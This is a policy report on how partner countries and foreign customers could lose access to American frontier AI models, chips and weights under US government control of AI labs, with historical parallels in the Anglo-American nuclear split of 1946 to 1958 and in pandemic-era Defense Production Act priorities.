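# Allied and partner access to frontier AI models and computing power after a US government takeover of AI labs

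## What a takeover could mean, and what partners stand to lose

Governments, hospitals and businesses in many countries use AI built and run by a few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A US government takeover of these companies means any arrangement, with or without government ownership, in which officials, rather than the company, decide what it builds and whom it serves. Foreign customers' access to frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) would then depend directly on decisions in Washington.

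The US government had not taken over any AI lab by 6 December 2026, but it had already interrupted foreign access to AI models. In June it barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone because, according to Tech Policy Press, it could not reliably screen users by nationality.

Three hypothetical partners rely on American AI in different ways. A hospital in Denmark sends doctors' notes over the internet to an American model, which returns draft letters to patients. A ministry in Japan runs an American model on its own servers, using a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An investor in the Gulf owns a data centre full of American chips and rents it to an American AI company. Immediately after a takeover, all three would still have their contracts, but a different party would decide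 whether to honour them.

### From orders to ownership

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places the formal seizure of a company at the extreme end of a wide range of government controls. The four that matter most to foreign customers, from lightest to heaviest, are orders under existing law, priority claims on production, a government shareholding and full ownership.

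Orders under existing law leave the company in private hands and restrict what it may do. Export controls are the orders that affect foreigners most directly. They require a company to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs this system for civilian items and for items with both civilian and military uses. It can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS used this discretion in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for chip sales to China case by case, for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips.

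Technology can be exported through shipping, but also when someone reads a blueprint, hears an explanation or receives a file, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains. Under the rule on deemed exports, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If a Danish engineer on a work visa reads controlled code in a San Francisco office, the code has legally been exported to Denmark. The rule exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

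BIS can impose a licence requirement by putting a type of item on a public list, which binds everyone who deals in it, or by sending one named company an "is-informed letter", which requires that company to get a licence for specified exports. The June order was an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented because it covered access to the models as well as the models themselves. The order's legal basis is uncertain. A customer with hosted access, such as the Danish hospital, receives answers while the weights stay on the provider's machines, and an essay for the Harvard Law Review questions whether that is an export or a "release" at all. The essay also notes that Commerce could in principle have put the models on the list instead.

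Under an order like this, the Commerce Department decides whether foreign customers can use the models it names, and the company decides everything else, including how cautiously to comply. A cautious company may cut off more people than the order requires. The June letter was not a takeover, since it concerned two models and left Anthropic free to build what it liked. Standing orders across all of a company's models would be much closer to one.

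The government could claim priority on production, requiring companies to fill its orders first, as it did for medical supplies in the pandemic. Sales to Denmark would still be allowed, but a company that had to reserve capacity for the military would have less left for everyone else, because inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, takes chips and electricity every time. Officials would decide how much to take, and the company would divide the remainder among its other customers, foreign and American.

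The effect of a government shareholding is harder to predict because it depends on how many votes the government holds. The present administration has bought into 40 companies in a little over a year, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Its 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel made it the largest single shareholder. A stake of that size brings influence, but management would still choose the customers. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) points out that with 51 percent of an ordinary company's stock, the government could hire and fire directors and executives. It could therefore set policy on foreign sales.

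If the US government fully owned the labs, its officials, or managers they appointed, would decide which foreign customers to serve. They would still consider revenue from abroad, but they would also weigh trade disputes, troop deployments and votes at the United Nations.

This ranking by government control over the company is a poor guide to the risk for customers abroad. An export order, the weakest of the four, can cut off every foreigner in a day, while a small shareholding might change nothing for them. A partner government assessing its exposure should probably look first at the powers the US government already has.

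### Five kinds of access

What a partner would lose depends on which of five kinds of access it has: hosted access, data centres on its own soil, chips, model weights, and the chance to test a model before its release. Some of these losses would do harm much sooner than others.

Partners would lose hosted access first, because a provider can cut it off by changing a setting. A Danish hospital's next request would then fail. If the hospital had prepared, it could switch to another provider within hours or days, but only to one the same order does not cover.

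A Gulf investor with a data centre on home soil would still keep the land, the power supply and perhaps the chips after a takeover. But if an American company operates the machines and supplies the model, it can withdraw its engineers, its software updates and the model's weights, leaving the investor with working hardware but no frontier model to run on it. This could take anywhere from a day to many months, depending on the contracts and on who holds the administrator passwords.

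A country cut off from new chips would suffer no immediate damage, because its installed chips would keep working, but its share of world AI computing capacity would shrink as others added more. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country that bought no more chips would have about 30 percent of its original share after one year and about 9 percent after two.

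A copy of the weights is the most durable form of access. The Japanese ministry can run its copy for as long as it has suitable chips, and with an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, no order from Washington can delete the copies already abroad. But the ministry loses the next version. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that open models lag closed ones by more than six months overall and by about three months in certain capabilities. It expects security agencies to press developers not to publish once open models become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap. Licences also limit use. Meta's terms for its Llama models, for example, rule out most military applications.

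The loss of testing before release would be the hardest to notice. A government that examines a model early can learn what the model could do to the country's banks and power stations, and can start repairs. Without early testing, nothing goes wrong until release day, when defenders and attackers start at the same time. According to The Cairo Review, a 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to show the US federal government their models before release. Foreign governments see models before release only if the company or Washington agrees.

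A partner could avoid all these losses by never relying on American models, but that could leave it weaker in other ways. In their memo, Abecassis and colleagues describe the choice as one between dependency and weakness. States that adopt American or Chinese systems expose themselves to data theft, service restrictions and bad terms of trade, while those that hold back may fall behind in productivity, science and defence. The memo proposes that mid-sized countries avoid this choice by building frontier models together, which requires compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

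### Who has the compute

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the distribution of AI computing power at about 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 5 percent for the European Union. The American and Chinese figures go back to a count of large chip clusters by location, made by the research group Epoch AI, as of May 2025. A chart in the memo shows about 1.08 million H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. Even allowing for growth between the two estimates, Epoch AI's count was a sample that left out most of the world's chips.

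Newer estimates that use other methods give a similar share for the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 analysis of customs records that puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. By ownership, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of world AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI estimate puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips. Those chips may make up about a third of China's compute, according to another Epoch AI estimate.

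| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 | Large clusters, by location | about 75% | 15% | 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute added since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% | not given |
| Epoch AI and Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips, by owner | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | not given |

For Europe the outlook is flat: Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a share of around 5 percent in 2031.

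A chip in a Danish data centre counts as European compute by location, but if Microsoft owns it, Washington could control its use through an order to Microsoft. A country's share of compute on its own soil therefore overstates what it could keep running against Washington's wishes. The United States also depends on a foreign supplier, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. This gives Taiwan some leverage, but organisations elsewhere, such as a Danish hospital, cannot use it.

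### Three risks for an importer

Most countries will therefore have to import frontier AI. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht sorts the dangers of this into three levels and argues that each needs a different defence.

The mildest outcome is worse terms. The supplier raises its prices, or drops the full-strength model from next year's contract. Ordinary software companies do this when their customers can't easily switch, and the usual defence is to build systems so that one supplier's model can replace another's.

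The next risk is a squeeze on supply, which Leicht compares to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. A provider short of computing power may prefer to use it for training a new model or serving domestic customers, or may hold some back to keep prices up. Oil importers keep reserves for such times, but nobody can stockpile AI capability, because the computing has to happen when the question arrives. Contracts offer limited protection, since an exporter can always plead a shortage that the contract does not cover. Leicht recommends buying inference from several providers in several countries and building some compute at home despite the cost.

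The gravest of the three risks is an outright cut-off, for which the comparison is Russia. Leicht regards this as a nuclear option because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. Importers cannot eliminate this risk at a bearable price, but they can keep a few secure data centres for national-security work and support a second-rank developer in an allied country as a fallback. For all three risks, Leicht mainly recommends long-term import agreements backed by governments.

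A takeover would weaken some of these protections. A customer can switch from OpenAI to Anthropic to escape a greedy supplier, but switching wouldn't help if the government controlled both. Lost revenue would also be less of a deterrent to a cut-off, because a developer backed by the US Treasury can survive losing its foreign customers. On the other hand, officials might be more careful about ordering a cut-off if no company would share the blame for the damage to America's reputation. Nobody has evidence yet on which effect would be larger.

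### Where the debate over a takeover stands

The American case for more control rests on security, and the companies supplied much of it themselves. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public because it could find and exploit software flaws, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that does this has already conceded that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. It is a short step from there to state control. If a model can find ways into computer networks at scale, a government charged with defending those networks has good reason to want a say in who uses it, particularly abroad, where users are hardest for it to investigate or prosecute.

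The article describes a staged path, often called soft nationalization, and treats a sudden seizure as unlikely. The companies stay in private hands but come to operate like defence contractors. First the government learns what they are doing through reports and tests. Then it attaches conditions to the release of models, such as limiting access to trusted users. After that it directs capacity and integrates the companies into classified work. Government ownership becomes a serious option only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a major training run that officials learn of too late. According to the article, the United States "is not close to formal nationalization today". The second stage matters most for partners, because a list of trusted users can exclude foreigners long before the government owns any shares.

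Talk of ownership has nonetheless become common. On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had called for the public to own half of the large AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a 5 percent stake in each leading company for US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A 5 percent stake would bring the Treasury some income but leave the companies to choose their customers, whereas half of the voting stock could give the government control of that choice.

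A government could also take control of a lab without buying half of its shares. In November 2026, Porcaro described how this might work at Anthropic, whose stock-market filing separates voting power from economic ownership. One special share, for a trust, carries the right to appoint a majority of the board. Another, for a company belonging to the founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither has any claim on the firm's economic value. The US Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays "just compensation", which for these two shares might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic then hoped to go public. Porcaro thinks such a seizure may be unlikely any time soon. Shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, a court could find the method too novel, and a president acting without Congress could lose on that ground alone. The possibility matters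 to partners because they would see little change, with the same company still sending them the same invoices.

Some writers want full public ownership. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and would pay its owners nothing. Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so the plan would face an obvious challenge in court. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes every form of government control, from full ownership to equity stakes and profit-sharing. Thierer argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve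 support, which would harm competition, innovation and free speech. Thierer also argues that taxes and general regulation can deal with the real concerns.

Both are arguing about power inside the United States. Foreign customers come into the debate mainly through a warning in The Cairo Review that the more leverage Washington gains over releases, the more attractive open models, particularly Chinese ones, become to anyone who fears a sudden intervention. Leicht doubts that these models offer much protection. Open models usually trail the frontier by a generation, and nothing obliges Chinese developers to keep publishing them once other countries depend on them.

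## Nuclear weapons, 1943 to 1958: how Britain lost access and regained it

The atomic bomb is the closest precedent for an ally losing access to a technology under US government control. Britain helped the United States build it during the Second World War, and the American president promised in writing that the two countries would keep working together afterwards. In August 1946 Congress placed the technology under a government commission and made it a crime to pass its secrets to foreigners, including the British. Britain then built its own bomb, and in 1958 the United States began to share again.

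The order of events is weaker evidence than it first appears that an ally can get Washington to restore access just by building the technology itself.

### What Roosevelt promised

Britain was the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. Winston Churchill's government had made the decision by September 1941, after a committee of British scientists described in detail that July how to make one from uranium. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British showed no enthusiasm, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. They thought their science was better. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, was also "very much averse" to relying on a neighbour for such a weapon and being "completely at his mercy".

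A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant, while the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, run by the US army. John Anderson, the British minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". American officials had come to the same view, and for a time they stopped sharing information altogether.

Roosevelt and Churchill ended the standoff on 19 August 1943 by signing the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised never to use atomic weapons against the other, and to get the other's consent before using them against anyone else or sharing information about them with third parties. In return, Churchill gave up any British claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the President considered fair. A committee in Washington of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce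 materials and settle disputes. In July 1945 Britain gave its consent under the agreement to the atomic bombing of Japan.

Under the rules on sharing information, members of the committee and their immediate advisers could tell each other everything, and scientists working on the same research problem in the two countries could exchange ideas fully. But the two sides would share information on the design, construction and operation of large plants only as special arrangements allowed, and the purpose of those arrangements was to finish the bomb quickly. Britain therefore had the weakest promise of access to plant designs, which it would need more than anything else after the war.

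In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill made a broader written promise at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), usually called the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, provided that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Read literally, the United States could not leave without Britain's permission. But the document was only three short paragraphs and set out no procedure, and Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government. Roosevelt died in April 1945. When the British raised the document that summer, American officials could not find their copy and asked for a photocopy. The original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently filed there by someone who did not know what "tube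 alloys" meant.

### The refusal of 1946 and the McMahon Act

In November 1945 the new president, Harry Truman, signed a short memorandum with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada in favour of "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. The British soon announced that they would build large reactors to make plutonium, one of the two materials that can power a bomb, and asked for American help.

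Truman refused. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson's briefing for State Department colleagues, summarises the telegrams that followed. Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant plans for a plutonium reactor. Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to the results. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium supplies, where they gained, but much less readily where Britain would gain.

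The Americans had reasons beyond self-interest. They would have had to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which was then discussing international control of atomic weapons, and they feared that the publicity would damage those talks. They also doubted that plutonium reactors should be built in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

This exchange began in the spring, before Congress had legislated on the subject. The President had already interpreted the promise so narrowly that it required little of the United States.

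The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor in the Senate, ended what access Britain still had. It made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of every American plant that could produce enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb, and of all such material in the country, with compensation for any private owners of the material. The Act also cancelled patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making these materials, and it barred the Commission from licensing any foreign government. This gave the government nearly complete control of the technology, although the army already held most of the property.

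The Act also created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the explosive material, and using that material to generate power. This data was secret, whoever had discovered it, unless the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

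The death penalty for sharing restricted data applied only to people who intended to injure the United States, and only if a jury recommended it, although Brown describes the sharing itself as punishable by death. An American engineer who gave a reactor drawing to a British friend to help Britain risked up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine, which was enough to stop most conversations. The United States and Britain still shared intercepted messages under a separate 1946 agreement, the origin of today's Five Eyes.

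Under one clause of the Act, international arrangements took precedence over the Act where the two conflicted. The clause covered only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements approved by Congress, and only those made after the Act. It did not protect the wartime promises, because Roosevelt's two secret papers predated the Act and had neither form of approval.

### What Congress knew

Senator Brien McMahon's original bill allowed some international exchange of scientific information. In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Montreal. According to Brown, the news strengthened those who opposed any exchange, and the heading of the bill's section on information changed from "Dissemination" to "Control".

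The members of Congress who voted for the Act did not know about the wartime agreements. The new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first heard of the Quebec terms in May 1947, nine months after Truman signed the Act. McMahon apologised to Churchill for this in the early 1950s, according to the UK Defence Journal.

Telling Congress about the wartime promises earlier might simply have ended them sooner. The apology suggests that they would have survived, but this seems doubtful given how senators reacted when they did find out. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a November 1947 meeting with two leading Republicans, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper. The State Department proposed to scrap Britain's right of consent over the bomb and to move most of Britain's uranium across the Atlantic. Vandenberg thought this a sound basis for talks, and said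 he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to England if it failed.

### Uranium for information

Britain held uranium ore that the Americans wanted. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain had no working reactors to use its half, so its stockpile grew to about 3,200 tons while the American bomb programme ran short of ore.

Robert Lovett told the Joint Committee that when talks opened, the British delegates had orders not to ship a single pound of uranium (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). His team answered that nobody in the West could feel secure if American bomb production slowed. The delegates went home to consult and came back ready to agree. Britain was also waiting for American aid under the Marshall Plan, which probably played some part.

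The deal of January 1948, known as the modus vivendi, gave the United States all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years and a claim on most of the British stockpile. It cancelled the Quebec Agreement, and with it Britain's say over the use of the bomb. Britain received information in nine subjects, including health and safety, the detection of distant nuclear explosions and the design of one type of reactor. "We stand to learn more than we give," Lovett told the committee. Arneson acknowledged in his briefing that, because of the 1946 Act, the United States shared less than Britain wanted even in these subjects.

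Britain's uranium got the Americans to negotiate, but Britain's need for American money and protection outweighed the leverage it provided. A partner that controls a scarce input to AI today might find its own leverage limited in the same way.

### Building alone

Britain was already moving towards its own bomb before the McMahon Act cut off American cooperation. Attlee told ministers in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city, according to a chronology from the British Academy. In December, eight months before the Act, ministers authorised a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium. The cut-off removed the main alternative to a British bomb, and in January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to make weapons. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin told them that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American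 monopoly".

Attlee kept the main economic ministers out of that meeting, which suggests that the cost was a concern. Wartime planners had estimated that one uranium enrichment plant would cost up to £50 million, and that a complete British project would need 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel. Because of those estimates, the government had tried again for American help. By 1947 it had less money and no prospect of that help. The British Academy describes cost as a continual worry for every cabinet that dealt with nuclear weapons, though France's burden was later almost always several times higher.

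British spies for the Soviet Union made matters much worse. Klaus Fuchs, head of theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, confessed in early 1950 to passing bomb secrets to Moscow. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected the next year. He had told the three-country committee set up under the Quebec Agreement that Britain meant to build atomic weapons. American officials who had feared leaks through Britain turned out to be right. But Fuchs had learned his secrets during the wartime partnership at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, so shutting Britain out in 1946 came too late to protect them.

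Congress loosened the rules slightly in October 1951, a year before Britain's first nuclear test. US Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to share data on reactors and the production of bomb material with another country, but not on weapon design. Every commissioner had to agree, the President had to approve in writing, and the other country's security had to be good enough. After Fuchs and Maclean, Britain was badly placed to meet the security requirement.

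### What reopened the exchange

Britain exploded its first atomic device in October 1952, but this was not enough to make the Americans reopen the exchange soon afterwards. In November the United States tested a thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its power from fusing atoms rather than splitting them, and Britain was behind again. The Soviet Union followed in August 1953. Churchill, prime minister again, recommended in July 1954 that Britain build a hydrogen bomb too.

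President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, thought the 1946 Act treated America's allies unreasonably, but little changed for Britain, partly because his atomic adviser, Lewis Strauss, was much less willing to share. Then in 1956 the US Air Force decided to show the Royal Air Force part of its bombing plans, because British bombers carrying British bombs were entering service and the two forces needed to avoid interfering with each other. This is decent evidence that an ally with its own capability can gain some access.

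The Suez crisis set cooperation back in late 1956. Britain and France tried to seize the Suez Canal from Egypt, the United States opposed them, and nuclear talks stopped. But the crisis could also be counted as a cause of the later agreement, since it brought down the British government and made Harold Macmillan, a wartime friend of Eisenhower's, prime minister. Both men wanted to repair relations, and talks resumed early in 1957.

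The decisive change came in October 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could probably carry a warhead to America. Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower to suggest pooling their efforts and soon went to Washington, where Eisenhower promised to encourage close collaboration between British and American scientists. The two governments had reached an understanding by the end of the month, after eleven years of American refusals.

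Britain's hydrogen bomb cannot explain that speed, because the first clearly successful test came in November 1957, after Eisenhower's promise. Tests that May and June gave disappointing yields of about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, and historians still argue over whether those devices were true hydrogen bombs.

But it may have helped with Congress, which still had to change the law. US Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958), approved on 2 July, allowed the President to transfer nuclear material for weapons only to a nation that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain was the only American ally that had tested an atomic weapon. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July, and it entered into force on 4 August, according to the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). Its preamble, in the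 later version published as IPFM's *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2014), repeats the law's wording in crediting both countries with "substantial progress".

Sputnik alarmed all of America's European allies, but none of the others received an agreement as broad as Britain's. Sputnik therefore explains the timing of the agreement better than the choice of partner. Britain's own nuclear programme seems to be the best explanation for that choice. However, Eisenhower had already settled on Britain when Congress wrote the condition, whose main purpose may have been to keep other allies out.

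Britain also had useful knowledge to trade. Eric Younson, a member of the British team at the technical talks that followed, recalled that the Americans called a recess after hearing how much the British had worked out alone. Britain could offer bases too. American bombers had operated from British airfields since 1948, and the United States wanted sites in Britain for its Thor missiles. It is impossible to tell from one case exactly how much each of these factors mattered. Britain probably needed its own bomb to regain full access, but having one was not enough, because it still lacked that access five years after its first test in 1952.

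### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is that an ally offered guaranteed access to American AI should ask whether Congress has approved the offer. The same question applies to current proposals modelled on the wartime partnership. Roosevelt's assurances were secret and personal, so Truman could reinterpret them, and Congress later overrode them. The 1958 agreement rested on a statute. When the two governments extended it in May 1959, the new text had to lie before Congress for sixty days, as Macmillan told Parliament (Hansard 1959). The agreement has outlasted a dozen presidents, and IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) includes amendments up to July 2024.

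Britain's exclusion is usually put at twelve years, from the 1946 Act to the 1958 agreement. Britain received some information throughout, but for nearly all of that time it had no access to American weapon designs.

Some differences weaken the comparison with AI. In 1946 the US government cut off an official partner, and no company lost a foreign customer. American AI companies already have customers around the world, and the risk of lost revenue and lawsuits would give Washington a reason for restraint that it did not have in 1946. Cutting off access to AI would also hurt far more people, and more visibly, whereas only a few officials and scientists knew what Britain had lost.

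Britain also lost access to new American nuclear knowledge when the McMahon Act took effect, but it kept what it already had. Nothing in the country stopped working, and British scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project used what they had learned to build a British bomb. The Japanese ministry with its own copy of a model's weights would be in a similar position after a takeover, but the Danish hospital, which has only hosted access, could lose the model it already uses.

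Speed matters most. Britain secretly decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947 and first tested one five years and nine months later. The bomb was still worth having, even though the United States tested the first hydrogen bomb a month afterward. If world AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a country that bought no new chips for five years and nine months would end up with about a thousandth of its original share. A model built at the end of that period with knowledge from its start would probably be of little use against then-current models.

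But catching up may also be quicker in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. Britain had to rediscover information that people could be imprisoned for sharing under American law, and in 1947 no country except the United States could have supplied it with a bomb. A country shut out of American AI today could start from open-weight models that are months behind the frontier.

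## Pandemic supplies in 2020 and 2021: when US orders came first

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States used Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies fill its orders for respirators and vaccines first. Such orders can leave foreign customers short even when selling to them remains legal. In 1946, by contrast, Congress ended Britain's access to American nuclear technology by making it a crime to share the secrets.

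### What a supplier has to do

Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when this is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). National defence is defined broadly and covers energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, as the Federal Register's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) sets out.

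The main instrument is the rated order, a purchase order that carries the symbol DO or DX and a code for the government programme it serves. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Priority ratings and rated orders*, DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before unrated orders. Ordinary commercial orders are unrated, whether the customer is in the United States or abroad. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, most of them routine.

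A company that receives a rated order must normally accept and fill it, regardless of what it has promised others. It may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order, according to the rule text in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*. The company may refuse in some cases, such as when it does not supply the item or the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale.

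If the company can meet the government's delivery date without disrupting other orders, its other customers are unaffected. If it can't, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preferential scheduling* (2020) requires it to put the rated order first, even if that means diverting goods that are ready to ship to someone else. The company must also use rated orders with its own suppliers, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extension of priority ratings*, so the shortage can spread to customers of companies that the government never contacted. The government can also add a rating to an existing contract, which then has priority from the day the supplier receives the change.

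The displaced customer's contract remains valid, but suing over it is difficult. The U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* bars liability for damages resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out a $24.5 million verdict that Eastern Air Lines had won against McDonnell Douglas, which had put military work for the Vietnam War first and delivered Eastern's jets late. The court held that the protection could extend to informal government requests. A court in Copenhagen or Tokyo might not accept an American statute as a defence, but a customer who won there would still not have the product it ordered.

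Title I also gives the government a stronger power, called allocation, to decide where materials, services or facilities go. Under the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), the Commerce Department uses allocations only when priority ratings cannot secure enough of these for national defence.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September. A stopgap spending law moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed that law on 2 September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The Act was therefore still in force on 6 December 2026, with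 five days left.

A lapse in the Defense Production Act would help foreign customers less than they might hope. During the 2025 gap, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. But they could arguably still place new rated orders under existing rated contracts that let them order as needed, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Suppliers' protection from lawsuits under the act never expires.

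The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. For that reason alone, Ackerman's plan to confiscate AI companies under the Act would probably need a new law.

### The 3M dispute, April 2020

On 2 April 2020 President Trump directed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to use the Defense Production Act to obtain as many N95 respirators from 3M as the agency thought appropriate. American hospitals were running out of these masks, which filter out fine particles. 3M was then making about 35 million a month in the United States.

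3M announced the next day that it would put FEMA's orders first. It also disclosed that the administration had asked it to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America, where the company was a critical supplier to health workers. 3M objected publicly, warning that other countries would retaliate and leave the United States with fewer respirators overall. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, pointed out that Canadian nurses crossed the border every day to work in Detroit's hospitals.

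On 6 April the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its factory in China, and could keep supplying Canada and Latin America from its American plants. At 35 million a month, those plants would have made about 105 million respirators in the same period, so the United States gained far more respirators from the imports than it gave up in exports. 3M could offer those imports because it had factories abroad, whereas an AI developer with most of its chips in the United States would have much less to offer.

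The government also used Title I to restrict exports. Under an allocation rule that took effect on 7 April, FEMA could hold shipments of respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves at the border and decide whether to keep them for American use. The rule exempted manufacturers that had been exporting under agreements since before the pandemic, provided they sold at least 80 percent of their American output in the United States. Later that month FEMA exempted shipments to Canada and Mexico. Other countries had to rely on the narrower exceptions or on FEMA's consent. The government can therefore restrict exports under Title I without using the Commerce Department's licensing system.

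### Vaccines, December 2020 to June 2021

The United States secured vaccines mainly by having its orders filled first. Officials attached priority ratings to the government's contracts with vaccine makers. The White House maintained that it had imposed no export ban, but the government had bought so much of the early American output that little remained for other buyers. Canada received its first Pfizer doses from Belgium, even though Pfizer had a plant across the border in Michigan.

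On 18 March 2021 the White House announced the first releases of vaccine to other countries, 2.5 million doses for Mexico and 1.5 million for Canada. Both shipments were loans of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which US regulators had not authorised for use at home. By the day of the announcement Americans had received more than 110 million doses of other vaccines. The first of Mexico's doses arrived on 28 March and Canada's on 30 March, about fifteen weeks after the American vaccination campaign began. Canada's shipment was enough to give one dose to about 4 percent of its people. Pfizer doses made in Michigan reached Canada in early May.

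The ratings also affected countries that were not trying to buy American vaccines. American suppliers of filters and other equipment had to fill rated orders first. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, a very large vaccine manufacturer, publicly appealed to President Biden to allow exports of raw materials. Later that month the US government redirected some supplies to India, and on 3 June it removed the ratings from the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi contracts, none of which was supplying the American vaccination campaign.

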